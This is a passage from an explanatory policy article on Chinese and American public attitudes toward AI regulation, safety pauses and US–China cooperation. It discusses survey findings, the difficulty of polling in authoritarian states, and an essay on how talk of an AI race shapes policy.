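The students wanted rules and thought cooperation was necessary for safety, but they did not want a pause. Similarly, in a Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation, 91% of respondents wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance, but only 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. By contrast, between 58% and 61% of Americans asked by YouGov in 2023 favoured a pause. Safety tests might therefore appeal to both publics more than a halt would.

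A more recent study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers used people's choices between proposals to estimate how much each feature mattered.

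| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI requires regulation (average agreement, from 1 to 7) | 5.59 | 5.40 |
| Safety or innovation | Leaned towards safety, but this could be chance | Clearly safety |
| Governments or companies | Governments, more strongly than in any other country | Governments |
| National or international rules | National | No clear preference |
| National or international rules for AI in war | Strongly national | No clear preference |

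The small difference in average agreement is weak evidence, because Chinese respondents also rated the individual proposals more highly than people elsewhere did, which the researchers put down to differences in how people use rating scales. The forced choices avoid this problem and suggest that the Chinese public would put less pressure on its government to favour safety than the American public would.

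The Chinese preference for national rules was strong for military AI, the one use that Trump and Xi discussed limiting in Shenzhen. That preference could make a pact less popular, but the experiment did not test whether people thought China should hold back if the United States did. Someone who wanted Beijing to make China's rules could support a pact in which each government wrote the same limit into its own law, but might object to the foreign inspectors the pact would probably need.

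The study also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 respondents who had none of these. The whole sample preferred safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, but this preference was about 8.5 points weaker among the elite than among the non-elite. The elite also preferred government rules more strongly, but the two groups did not differ clearly on national or international regulation.

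If China's ruling group shared this outlook, the people best placed to influence Xi would care less about safety than the public does. But the comparison combined all seven countries, so it does not show what Chinese elites think, and well-paid managers may not share the views of Politburo members. The analysis was also not planned in advance, so the finding is worth following up but not firm.

### How far to trust the polls

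Corvino and Li warn that people in an authoritarian state may give the answers they think are safe. Their survey was anonymous, but students had to provide their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment. Two questions, on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, touched on politics, and most students' answers matched the government's position.

Even a little caution among respondents can change such a result. Suppose that 50 out of 100 students sincerely think cooperation is necessary, and that 10 of the other 50 say so only to be safe. A poll would show 60% in favour, close to the survey's 61%, although opinion is evenly split. However, the students surveyed were willing to express concern about at least one sensitive subject. More of them chose surveillance and loss of privacy as their greatest concern about AI than chose any other risk, and the Chinese state is one of the world's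 heaviest users of surveillance technology.

Researchers can sometimes measure unwelcome opinions without making anyone admit to them. In a list experiment, half the respondents read three harmless statements and each report only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "China is developing AI too fast". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 1.9, the difference of 0.4 means that about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

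This method would not remove the effects of censorship. Someone who has never read about an AI accident may honestly say that AI is safe. That opinion could change quickly if the news got out, and a government that controls the news can influence when that happens. The seven-country study also recruited people through online panels. It set quotas for age, gender and education, but people who join such panels may still differ from those who don't.

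### Talk of a race in both countries

Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race*, a 2026 essay from Tsinghua University, that talk of an AI race is changing how policymakers, companies and the public in the United States and China see the countries' relationship. If people believe one country's gain is the other's loss, a leader who proposes cooperation seems to be giving something away. Each side may also mistake the other's precautions for hostile moves. For example, Beijing could see an American rule meant to stop a dangerous model from spreading as another attempt to hold China back.

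Xiao offers no survey evidence that talk of an AI race has changed public opinion in either country. American polls suggest that mentioning China can weaken support for limits on AI without reversing it. The Chinese experiments on territorial disputes make a similar effect plausible in China, but they don't show how large it would be.

Talk of an AI race can also spread from one country to the other. When a president tells Americans that they must beat China, Chinese newspapers can quote the remark, and the president can then quote an official Chinese reply about catching up. This can narrow what both leaders can accept, even if neither public was hostile at first.

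Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic while the two governments trust each other so little, and recommends smaller steps. Experts from both countries could exchange methods for testing AI safety, rehearse what to do when a system fails, and agree on what basic terms mean. The governments could also set up ways to contact each other when they can't tell whether an AI incident is an accident or an attack, similar to the channel they announced in September 2026. None of these steps would require public demand in either country, and officials could begin most of them before either public had formed an opinion.
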